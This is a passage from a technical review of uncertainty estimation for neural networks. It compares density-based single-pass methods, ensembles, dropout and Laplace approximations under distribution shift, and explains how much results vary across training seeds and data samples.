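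The Pascal VOC images were not shifted, so the result does not show how well DDU would work at dusk or in rain. The two groups also computed the density differently. Postels and colleagues computed it on a coarse feature map and then enlarged the result to full size, which may have blurred it near the edges of objects. Mukhoti and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate example when fitting the Gaussians. With so many differences, the conflict can't be attributed to the shift alone.

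### Why density can rank errors badly

Postels and colleagues attribute the poor results of DDU, MIR and DCU to their use of feature density, which does not account for the predicted class probabilities. An input's position in feature space gives some indication of whether the prediction is right, but the features also contain other information that can make an input look unusual without making it hard to classify.

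In the earlier example with one feature and class means of 0 and 4, the class is clear for an input at −2, but any prediction at 2 is wrong half the time. Softmax entropy correctly ranks the input at 2 as more uncertain, while density ranks the input at −2 as more uncertain because the density is lower there.

The paper supports this explanation by noting that SNGP, the best single-pass method, is the only one whose score comes from its predictive distribution. But DUQ also takes its score from its class outputs, and it did worse than softmax entropy. SNGP's score in these experiments depends on the sum of the exponentiated logits, which the class probabilities don't determine, since adding 1 to every logit would change the sum but not the probabilities. A more direct test would compare density with softmax entropy on DDU's own network, but the paper compares DDU only with a separately trained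 softmax network.

### What DDU's corruption results measure

Mukhoti and colleagues also evaluated DDU on CIFAR-10-C, using the four architectures from their other CIFAR tests. DDU again beat the other single-pass methods on all four and often matched an ensemble. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates corrupted images from clean ones, regardless of whether the network labelled them correctly, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those of Postels and colleagues.

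An uncertainty score that does well on this test can be worse at finding errors. If a network still classifies slightly blurred images correctly, flagging all of them sends many correct predictions for review. The detection result also may not hold for larger images, since DDU came last in the ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, which also used corrupted photographs.

Newer papers still test uncertainty under corruption by using it to detect corrupted images. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), all seven methods detected CIFAR-10-C images better as the corruption grew stronger. From the lowest severity to the highest, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 56% to 75% for an ordinary classifier and from 59% to 80% for the best method. A random score would get about 50% if there were equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. *GEM-FI* (2026)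 runs a similar test and notes that detecting corruption differs qualitatively from detecting new classes, because corruption doesn't change the correct label. Neither test shows which predictions an operator should reject.

### Combining density with the softmax

A fairer test of DDU would use both of its scores, density and softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues scored DDU by density alone, but Mukhoti and colleagues rank familiar inputs by softmax entropy.

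In the one-feature example, an unfamiliar input at 10 has a log-density of −19.6, but the softmax assigns it to the second class with near certainty. A rule that rejects inputs with log-densities below −10, and then those with high entropy, would reject the inputs at 10 and 2 and accept the one at −2. Entropy alone would accept the input at 10, and a density threshold strict enough to reject the input at 2 would also reject the one at −2.

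Gradual shifts make this rule harder to apply. As rain gets heavier, density may fall steadily, without an obvious point where the softmax stops being trustworthy. Density can instead be used to adjust the confidence continuously. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for 3D object detectors. Ordinary calibration methods lost most of their benefit on corrupted data, while versions that used density did consistently better. Density also improved the calibration of class probabilities for detectors trained and calibrated on driving scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. These experiments measured calibration, so they don't establish that combining density with softmax confidence is better at ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

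The two kinds of score can at least carry different information. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and they recommend combining such separate scores.

### Tissue images and other natural shifts

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores across many kinds of shift, including one from medicine. They used the area under the risk–coverage curve, with the error rate as the risk. The table gives results as percentages for vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The softmax score is the largest class probability.

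| Test data | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, shifted (Camelyon) | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |

The Mahalanobis score did worse on all six shifts that left the labels unchanged (four are in the table) and better on most of the tests with new classes. This supports Postels and colleagues' finding with a newer architecture and a different feature-based score. The metric also depends on each network's accuracy, so the gaps may not come entirely from the scores.

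Monte Carlo dropout was one of the two best methods on corrupted CIFAR images in the earlier study, but it failed on the shifted tissue images. With the transformer, its average error rate was 30.4%, almost five times that of the ordinary softmax. A hospital choosing a method for these tissue images would therefore have made a serious mistake by relying on the CIFAR results.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that can make softmax scores look worse than they are. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than most changes of method produce in these comparisons.

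### Molecules and materials

The ranking can reverse in the physical sciences. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compares an ensemble with three single-pass methods on networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The single-pass methods are a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features, an evidential network, and a network that outputs a variance along with its prediction.

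On small organic molecules, with training and test examples from the same simulations, the Gaussian mixture scored worst on every uncertainty measure, although within the error bars of the other methods. In a second experiment, on ammonia, the 78 training geometries had energies of 0 to 5 kilocalories per mole and the 200 test geometries were spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the test data shifted gradually away from the training data. Here the Gaussian mixture and the ensemble ranked errors best, and the predicted variance ranked them worst.

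The reversal probably occurs because the training values come from quantum-mechanical calculations and contain almost no noise. Errors then come mostly from lack of knowledge, which tends to grow with distance from the training data. In image classification, many errors are confusions between familiar classes, where density can be high.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the scores helped improve the networks. They used each method to find ammonia geometries with high uncertainty, added 40 of them to the training data and retrained. The share of simulations that stayed physically plausible rose from 33% to 85% with the Gaussian mixture, and by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points with the other methods. On silica glass, a harder problem, all four methods ranked errors fairly well, but the best method depended on the metric. No single-pass method consistently matched the ensemble across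 the three materials.

### Whether the 2022 ranking still holds

Among uncertainty scores for image classifiers, those based only on feature distance or density tend to rank low, and this result has been more consistent than the rest of the ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well scores identified errors on ImageNet photographs at five levels of corruption. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, however, the scores became worse at finding errors as accuracy fell.

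They suggest that ImageNet's variety makes the estimates more robust. The CIFAR-10 networks also had a different architecture, so the data may not be the only cause. The large differences between methods on CIFAR-10-C are therefore a poor predictor of how the methods would compare on networks trained on larger datasets. On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, most methods ranked errors about as well as an ordinary softmax, within 0.014 AUROC.

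The error rate among accepted predictions can rise as accuracy falls, even if AUROC stays constant. Suppose a threshold always rejects 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones. At 80% accuracy, it accepts 64 right and 4 wrong predictions out of 100, an error rate of 6%. If accuracy falls to 25%, it accepts 20 right and 15 wrong ones, and the error rate rises to 43%.

Calibration is a separate problem. Drawing on a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, Valdenegro-Toro reports that ECE worsens as corruption increases and concludes that confidence is no longer a useful proxy for accuracy under severe shift. Mucsányi and colleagues found calibration much more stable on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so this conclusion may also depend on the data and network.

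Modern pretraining does not guarantee stability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen encoders (pretrained feature extractors), including recent DINOv3 models, on satellite and aerial images, with the same kind of simple classifier on top of each. As simulated cloud and other corruptions became more severe, the encoders' ranking on clean images became a poor guide to their ranking on corrupted ones. On two datasets where every encoder received ordinary colour images, ECE without cloud was about 0.02 both for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the first group and 0.25 for the second.

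The features from the satellite and aerial encoders moved less under corruption, although they lost just as much information about the task. A density score might also miss the shift, because the features of cloudy images would stay close to those of clear ones. Ensembles did not fix the overconfidence, because their members shared a frozen encoder and could not disagree about information that the encoder had lost.

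The study tested a Gaussian process on top of the frozen features, which resembles SNGP's head, but did not test DDU or SNGP itself. The Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Abstention based on confidence also failed. At the highest cloud severity, the networks averaged only 15% accuracy, but their confidence scores were so high that they abstained on almost no images.

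## Retraining to measure how much the estimate varies

A test on rainy scenes or cloudy satellite images gives a result for one trained network. A network retrained with a new random seed may be just as accurate but do much better or worse on the same test. The only direct way to measure how much the result varies is to train several networks and compare their results.

### Why equally accurate networks differ

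In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. The training data don't determine which of these networks results, so the outcome depends on random choices such as the starting weights.

In the tomato example, suppose the ripe tomatoes are also all matt and the unripe ones all glossy. A network that encodes only colour sorts them as well as one that encodes both colour and gloss, but only the second lets the uncertainty head detect that a glossy red ball is unlike any of the tomatoes.

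D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the network that was most accurate on ordinary images would not have reliably found a robust one.

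They also fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random initialisation. Two of these networks were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. Predictions made with 80% confidence could therefore be correct at different rates depending on which network a clinic received.

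OOD scores can vary even more. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. On the same OOD images, the networks' FPR95 ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% with RankFeat, a score that removes the strongest component of the features. The FPR95 of the largest softmax probability varied much less, from 55.7% to 61.0% on a set of nature photographs.

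Other feature-based and gradient-based scores vary less. *GradPCA* (2025) reports that the AUROC of its gradient-based score stayed within about 3 points across ten VGG-16 networks. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), five runs of a Mahalanobis-based detector had average AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. That standard deviation is large compared with many published differences between methods, although the paper describes the result as robust. If two methods had this standard deviation and their true averages differed by 0.01, the worse one would score higher in about one in five single-run comparisons.

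### What to vary

Before retraining, the user should fix the task, test images, uncertainty score and metric. It then makes sense to vary one thing at a time, starting with the change that takes the least compute.

| What changes | What the comparison measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to fit the head, with a frozen network | Variation due to fitting the head on limited data | Variation in the features |
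| Seed | Variation due to starting weights and the order of examples | The effect of a different training sample |
| Training sample and seed | Variation to expect with new data from the same source | The effect of data from another hospital or camera |
| Recipe, with several seeds for each | The effect of the recipe on this task and architecture | Which setting caused the effect, if several changed |
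| Architecture, with several seeds for each | The effect of changing the network under a given recipe | The effect of architecture alone, if each network needs its own recipe |

Refitting a density or distance head takes little computation, because the features are already available. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, resampled the data behind a score based mainly on the distance to the nearest class mean. Leaving out a penalty term that affects only some inputs, they found that the score's standard deviation is approximately

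T(x) = σ(x) / √n,

where n is the number of examples in the nearest class and σ(x) is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. This formula, with the penalty included, closely matched the resampling results on four image datasets. The chance that refitting moves an input to the other side of a threshold t is then about Φ(−|s − t| / T), where s is the input's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

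For example, with a spread of 4 and 400 examples, T is 0.2, and an input that scores 0.2 above the threshold has a 16% chance of falling below it. With 100 examples, T is 0.4 and the chance is 31%. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, class sizes range from 80 to 4,693. If the classes had equal spreads, scores near the rarest class would have almost eight times the standard deviation of those near the most common class.

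Varying the seed requires retraining the network. Someone who starts from a downloaded network can usually vary only the fine-tuning seed, so every run starts from the same pretrained features. The results may then vary less than they would with separately pretrained networks.

Comparing recipes or architectures also requires several seeds for each option. Krumpl and colleagues tested one network per recipe, and *Mahalanobis++* did the same in its comparison of 44 downloaded networks, so chance may account for part of the difference between any two recipes. With five seeds per recipe, a user can check whether the gap between recipes is large compared with the variation within each one.

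### Splitting the variance

To separate the effects of data and seed, a user can draw several training samples and train several networks on each. The result for training sample d and seed s is

y_ds = m + a_d + e_ds,

where m is the overall average, a_d is the effect of the training sample and e_ds is the remaining effect of the seed.

Suppose a hospital draws five data samples, trains four networks with different seeds on each, and measures each network's AUROC in percentage points. The variance among networks trained on the same sample is 4, and the variance among the five sample averages is 3. Seeds account for 4/4 = 1 of that 3, because each average includes only four networks, which leaves 2 for the data. The result for a single network therefore has a variance of 2 + 4 = 6, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a third of the variance comes from the data.

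Five samples give only a rough estimate of the data's contribution, and the subtraction can give a negative number, which users normally treat as zero. For designs with unequal numbers of runs or more sources of variation, *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) uses mixed-effects models, which estimate all the contributions together.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* applies a similar design to the mutual information of class predictions. For CIFAR-10, this meant training 25 networks on each of 25 resampled training sets, plus another 25 on the full data. The part of the uncertainty due to resampling was, on average, 0.11 times as large as the part due to seeds. The ratio was 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on a set of news articles and 0.66 on a skin-lesion dataset with 900 training images. Varying only the seed would therefore miss about 10% of the combined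 uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on the skin lesions. These ratios may not hold for feature density, which the study did not measure.

Averaging over test sets can hide variation between seeds. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to estimate its uncertainty. For one probe, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 for the average over three. The paper cites the smaller figure to support its single-seed results. But if the variation were equally large on each of the three datasets and independent between them, averaging alone would reduce the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.06. A user who cares about one kind of input needs to know the variation on that kind.

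*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, deals with this by estimating a separate variance for the interaction between seed and test item. It also repeats the evaluation of each trained network to measure evaluation noise. Most single-pass scores have no such noise, but DUE's score does because it is calculated from 32 random draws.

Recipes and architectures need different treatment from seeds. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, recommend averaging over a factor only if its levels are interchangeable and the reported result is not tied to a particular level. Seeds meet this condition, but architectures do not, because a user deliberately chooses a ResNet-50 or a VGG-16.

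Li and Ni compare two language models on science questions. One model trailed by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples and led by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average, a 6.4-point lead, hides this reversal. Averaging DDU's results over ResNets and VGG-16 would similarly hide that DDU beat the ensembles on the ResNets and lost to them on VGG-16.

### Agreement on individual inputs

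Two networks that each detect 70 of 100 OOD inputs have the same detection rate, but they may detect as few as 40 of the same inputs. Each network misses 30, so if they miss entirely different inputs, both detect only the remaining 40. If their detections were independent, both would detect about 49 of the same inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions on ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in unusual settings. The accuracy of their 50 ResNets had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of the images. They disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images. The average accuracy on ObjectNet was 26%, which left much more room for networks to make different mistakes.

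*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* found almost the same regret rankings of methods for two training seeds, but the scores of individual images could still have changed. Two additional measures would show whether they did.

One measure is the rank correlation between the scores that two networks give to the same inputs. It's best to calculate it separately for familiar and OOD inputs. In the earlier example, retraining swaps the scores of two familiar inputs (1 and 2) and of two OOD inputs (3 and 4). The correlation within each pair is −1, but the correlation over all four inputs is 0.6. It is positive only because both networks score OOD inputs higher than familiar ones.

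The other measure is the overlap of the flagged inputs, the number flagged by both networks divided by the number flagged by at least one. Because raw scores can differ in scale, each network needs its own threshold, such as one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. In the example with 100 OOD inputs, the overlap is 0.40 if the networks share 40 of their 70 detections and 1 if they share all 70. Overlap is closer to what an operator experiences than rank correlation, which also counts changes of order far from the threshold.

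With more than two networks, a user can summarise agreement by the reliability, which is the share of the variation between inputs that would reappear with a new seed. If one network's scores have reliability ρ, the average of K networks' scores has reliability

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging four networks raises the reliability to 0.8. The averaged score needs four passes, so someone who plans to deploy a single network should report ρ itself. Scores on different scales need converting to ranks before averaging.

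Features are harder to compare than scores, because the same position in two networks' feature vectors can represent different things. Li and Ni found that individual features in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 had a reliability of 0.003. After they rotated the features of different networks to match one another, reliability rose to 0.813 on images not used for the matching. The networks had therefore learned much of the same information in different coordinates. A rotation alone would not change a Mahalanobis score, so networks whose raw features disagree can still give similar scores.

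The networks can agree perfectly and still all be wrong. If every training run maps the red ball to the same features as a ripe tomato, every network will accept it. Lee and Kang likewise point out that a detector can be confidently wrong every time its head is refitted.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose five seeds give an average AUROC of 90 points with a standard deviation of 2.64. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

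90 ± 2.78 × 2.64 / √5 = 90 ± 3.3,

where 2.78 is the value from the t distribution for five runs. This interval describes the average over all the networks that the recipe could produce. An operator who deploys a single new network needs a prediction interval, which replaces 1/√5 with √(1 + 1/5) and gives 90 ± 8.0.

The standard deviation is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 7.6 points from five runs. If a second method has the same standard deviation over its own five seeds, the two averages need to differ by about 3.9 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Training both methods on the same resampled datasets and analysing the differences can narrow this interval, because some datasets will be harder for both.

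None of these intervals accounts for the choice of test images. If one network detects 70 of 100 OOD images, the standard error of its detection rate from the choice of images is about 4.6 percentage points. A user with few test images may gain more from collecting additional images than from training a sixth network.

The calculations also assume that results follow a normal distribution. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and forecasting models with 100 seeds per experiment. The results departed significantly from normality in 12 of 28 distributions for image classification and 59 of 94 for forecasting. Most of the image classification departures were mild. Coakley and Gundersen measured accuracy and forecasting error, so the distributions of OOD scores could look different.

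Five runs are especially likely to miss rare failures. If 5% of training runs go badly wrong, five runs have a 77% chance of including no failures. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When that many runs would be too expensive, testing the particular network that will be deployed matters more than estimating the average across networks trained the same way.

### When a single run misleads

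*A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how far one run can be from the average. They used six regression datasets and nine training set sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 repetitions at each size. One of their methods is a small network that predicts a value and, through a variance head, the variance around it in a single pass.

They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed value. A lower score is better. The table shows the results at the training size where the single network was least stable. The relative error is the typical distance between one run's CRPS and the average of the 50 runs, as a percentage of that average.

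| Dataset and training size | Single network, relative error | Single network, runs within 10% of average | Ensemble of five, relative error | Ensemble of five, runs within 10% of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Kin8nm), 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| Bicycle rentals (Seoul Bike), 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% | 91.4% | 16.4% |
| Power use (Tetouan), 20 | 77.3% | 0% | 80.3% | 12.0% |

The relative errors reported for Seoul Bike may be too high. By the paper's definition, relative error should equal the standard deviation divided by the average. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.48 and an average of 0.95 for the single network, so the relative error should be about 51%. The same calculation gives about 50% for the ensemble. The relative errors reported for the other two datasets agree with the appendix to within two percentage points. But even a relative error of 51%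 would make a single run a poor guide to the method's average performance.

More data did not always make the results steadier. On Kin8nm, the standard deviation of the single network's CRPS rose from 0.11 with 100 training examples to 0.34 with 500, then fell to 0.01 with 1,000. Stability measured on a small pilot dataset may therefore not hold when the dataset grows.

The loss appears to be part of the cause. For an observed value y, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ², the usual loss is

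½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The gradient that corrects the predicted mean μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ², so predicting a standard deviation σ of 10 instead of 1 makes the correction 100 times weaker. A network that fits some examples badly can therefore predict a large variance for them and stop improving. Zhan and colleagues tried a modified loss, β-NLL, under which the correction would be only 10 times weaker. β-NLL removed the peaks on all three datasets in the table. On Kin8nm, neither training for four times as long nor choosing the best of ten networks on validation data removed them.

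The peaks also did not appear on four classification datasets, where the networks have no variance head. This supports the loss-based explanation and means classifiers such as DDU should not be expected to show the large errors in the table.

Each repetition used both a new training sample and a new initialisation, so the study can't separate their effects. CRPS also depends on the whole prediction, including its mean and estimated noise, so the peaks show that predictive performance is unstable but don't measure how much an epistemic estimate changes for a particular input.

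## Comparing with ensembles and other multi-pass methods

A single network's uncertainty estimate may depend on how that network turned out. How much using several networks helps depends on what differs between them. In a typical deep ensemble, the members share their architecture, training recipe and training data, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of this kind in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

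### What an ensemble averages over

Averaging the scores of M networks that differ only in seed divides the seed's part of the variance by M but leaves the part due to the architecture, recipe and data unchanged. If the seed contributes a standard deviation of 2 and the rest contributes 3, the score's standard deviation is 3.6 for one network and 3.1 for an average of five, and it never falls below 3 however many networks are added.

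An ensemble's disagreement also depends on the seeds. If the members' outputs follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from M members has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 14% for 100. Retraining a five-member ensemble with new seeds can therefore considerably change its disagreement on an individual input.

### Varying the data as well as the seed

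*Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* measures what an ensemble over initialisations misses. The researchers trained about 46,000 neural operators (networks that map one function to another), using four architectures. For a problem with polynomials, they drew 50 training sets of 250 functions each and trained the same 15 initialisations on every set. For the Allen–Cahn differential equation, they used ten training sets and ten initialisations.

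Initialisation often explained the largest share of the variance in a network's average error, but the share depended on the architecture. On the Allen–Cahn problem with regular grids, initialisation explained over 80% of the variance for Fourier neural operators. For standard DeepONets, another common design, interactions between initialisation and training data, together with other randomness in training, explained more than 60%.

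The researchers treated the 15 networks trained on each polynomial dataset as an ensemble and compared the 80th percentile of its errors with that of all 750 networks. For the average error over many test functions, most ensembles came within 10% of the value for all 750 networks on grids of at least 75 points. They were much less accurate for individual test functions. The table shows how often the estimate was wrong by more than 10% or 30% on a 125-point grid.

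| Architecture | Wrong by more than 10% | Wrong by more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% of functions | 16% |
| DeepONet with polynomial trunk | 65% | 15% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% | 0.3% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |

Every dataset used the same 15 initialisations, so these discrepancies must come from the data, the interaction between the data and the initialisation, or remaining randomness in training. One training set may represent a particular test function well while another represents it badly, and such differences largely cancel in an average over many functions.

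An ensemble of networks that differ only in initialisation can understate the uncertainty about an individual input. Suppose networks trained on one dataset all predict near 5, while those trained on another all predict near 6. The networks within each ensemble barely disagree, although switching datasets would change the prediction by about 1. The ensembles in the study also sometimes overestimated the error percentile. The study calculated errors from known solutions, so it doesn't test how well disagreement would flag errors when the solution is unknown.

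### Disagreement can shrink in large networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. As the networks got wider, the ensembles' mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly, so the lower mutual information still ranked the inputs well. However, Kirsch cites a 2024 preprint by Fellaji and Pennerath that found OOD detection got significantly worse on CIFAR-10.

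The proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. In the earlier example, half of the networks give (0.99, 0.01) and the other half give (0.01, 0.99), so the mutual information is 0.637 nats. If we average random pairs from a large set of such networks, half of the pairs output (0.5, 0.5), and the mutual information computed across pairs falls to 0.319 nats. With larger groups it approaches zero, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

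Kirsch observed this effect by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups. As the groups grew from one network to 12, the mutual information between groups fell on SVHN images and OOD detection slowly got worse. This experiment establishes the effect for explicit groups of networks. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their survey that Kirsch has shown a similar collapse in large models, but Kirsch only hypothesizes that averaging happens inside a wide network.

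Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier. Their mutual information nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing images than the original network's softmax entropy. A simpler version works with some pretrained image networks. Removing a ResNet's final averaging over image positions gives up to 49 class predictions in a single pass. When Kirsch rejected the images on which these predictions disagreed most, accuracy on the remaining images was better overall than with softmax entropy, but calibration was worse. Temperature scaling removed much of the accuracy advantage.

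As disagreement between networks shrinks, their outputs depend less on the seed, which helps single-pass methods. But the networks can also all make the same mistake. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members of graph-network ensembles made very similar predictions even on shifted data, where errors grew. Under shift, the ensembles improved the log loss by less than 3%.

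*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that ensemble disagreement can fail as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in two ways. If the training objective fully determines the predictor, disagreement collapses below the true epistemic uncertainty. If it doesn't, disagreement can reflect randomness left over from initialisation, at a scale determined by an optimisation setting. A linear model with two weights illustrates the second failure. If the second input is zero in every training example, gradient descent never changes the second weight. The ensemble's variance for an input of (0, 1) is therefore the variance of that weight's starting values, and doubling their standard deviation quadruples it. The paper places practical ensembles between these two extremes.

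*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation of shrinking disagreement. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that an ensemble's disagreement reveals and a part that it misses. If the revealed part falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the missed part falls from 0.30 to 0.05, disagreement halves but its share of epistemic uncertainty doubles from 25% to 50%. The paper's scaling laws predict that this share grows in larger language models. This is compatible with Kirsch's finding, because Kirsch measured the amount of disagreement rather than its share. The paper also studies late branching, a less compute-intensive design in which several copies of a partly trained model continue training on differently ordered data.

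### One larger network instead of several

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images (correlation 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1).

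For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging has an exact formula:

average member's Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = variance between members.

By this equation, the variance measures how much averaging improves the prediction. (The paper prints the equation with the wrong sign, which would make the ensemble worse than its average member.) A larger network improved largely the same predictions as the ensemble did, so Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement among members estimates the benefit of more capacity.

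They also found that disagreement was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but so was the members' own average uncertainty. Among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical for shifted and ordinary images. On these datasets, disagreement therefore helped little in detecting shifted images once the members' individual outputs were known.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supports this interpretation with a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer on top of random features. With more features than training examples and no regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance between ensemble members is the expected squared difference between a finite-width network and the infinitely wide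 one.

When the random features are Gaussian, that variance is proportional to

r² / (D − N − 1),

where r² is the variance a Gaussian process would assign to the input, D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. With six training examples, increasing D from 200 to 400 roughly halves the variance, although the data haven't changed. The ranking of inputs still matches the Gaussian process. With more realistic features, even the ranking can differ, and Dern and colleagues found large deviations for ReLU features.

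Despite these results, ensembles can still be useful. The shifted datasets used by Abe and colleagues contained familiar classes, and disagreement among ensemble members may be more useful for detecting new ones. In the ImageNet-O experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, a single ResNet-50's softmax entropy performed close to chance, while a three-network ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.603 with predictive entropy and slightly more with mutual information.

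A larger network may also need more memory and compute than an ensemble. Making a convolutional network four times as wide gives it about 16 times as many weights, while an ensemble of four networks of the original width has four times as many. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

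### Runtime

Mukhoti and colleagues timed four methods on the Pascal VOC photographs.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| DDU | 264 ms |
| Ordinary softmax | 275 ms |
| Ensemble of three networks | 876 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 1,577 ms |

DDU does slightly more computation than a softmax network, so its 11 ms advantage probably comes from the implementation or the measurement. The ensemble took 3.2 times as long as the softmax network, and dropout took 5.7 times as long. Running the ensemble's members on separate processors would reduce the delay but not the total computation. All four methods labelled the images about equally well, so the only reason to use the extra computation would be the uncertainty estimate.

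### Cheaper alternatives to an ensemble

Several methods try to produce an ensemble's uncertainty without training and running several complete networks.

| Method | What varies between predictions | Training | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | all weights | five networks | five passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are switched off | one network with dropout | usually five or more passes |
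| Last-layer Laplace | last-layer weights | one network, then a quick fit | about one pass |
| BatchEnsemble | small adjustments to shared weights | one network | several members in one batch |
| Distilled ensemble | nothing | an ensemble, then one more network | one pass |

**Monte Carlo dropout** suits a network that already uses dropout, because it needs no new training. The dropout rate directly affects the result. If a feature contributes c to an output and dropout removes it with probability r, rescaling it otherwise to preserve the average, the resulting variance is

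c² r / (1 − r).

Raising the dropout rate r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes this variance nine times as large, even with the same weights. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the rate also controls regularisation during training, so a user can't tune the uncertainty independently. Every pass also uses a variation of the same trained network, which tends to make dropout underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

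**Last-layer Laplace** is the easiest option to add to a downloaded network. It fits a Gaussian around the trained last-layer weights, much as SNGP does, but uses the network's ordinary features. For a feature vector z and weight covariance V, the variance of the logit is zᵀVz. This grows with the square of the feature vector's length, while the logit grows in proportion to the length. Suppose two classes have logits of 4 and 0 and the variance is 20. As the feature vector gets longer, ordinary softmax confidence approaches 1, but with SNGP's correction it never exceeds 0.81.

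The method treats the feature extractor as fixed, so it can't correct feature collapse.

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) compares these methods and proposes its own multi-pass method. The table shows the AUROC for OOD detection. BloodMNIST contains images of blood cells, and PathMNIST contains images of tissue.

| Familiar data / OOD data | Dropout | Laplace | DDU | Ensemble of five |
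|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.919 |
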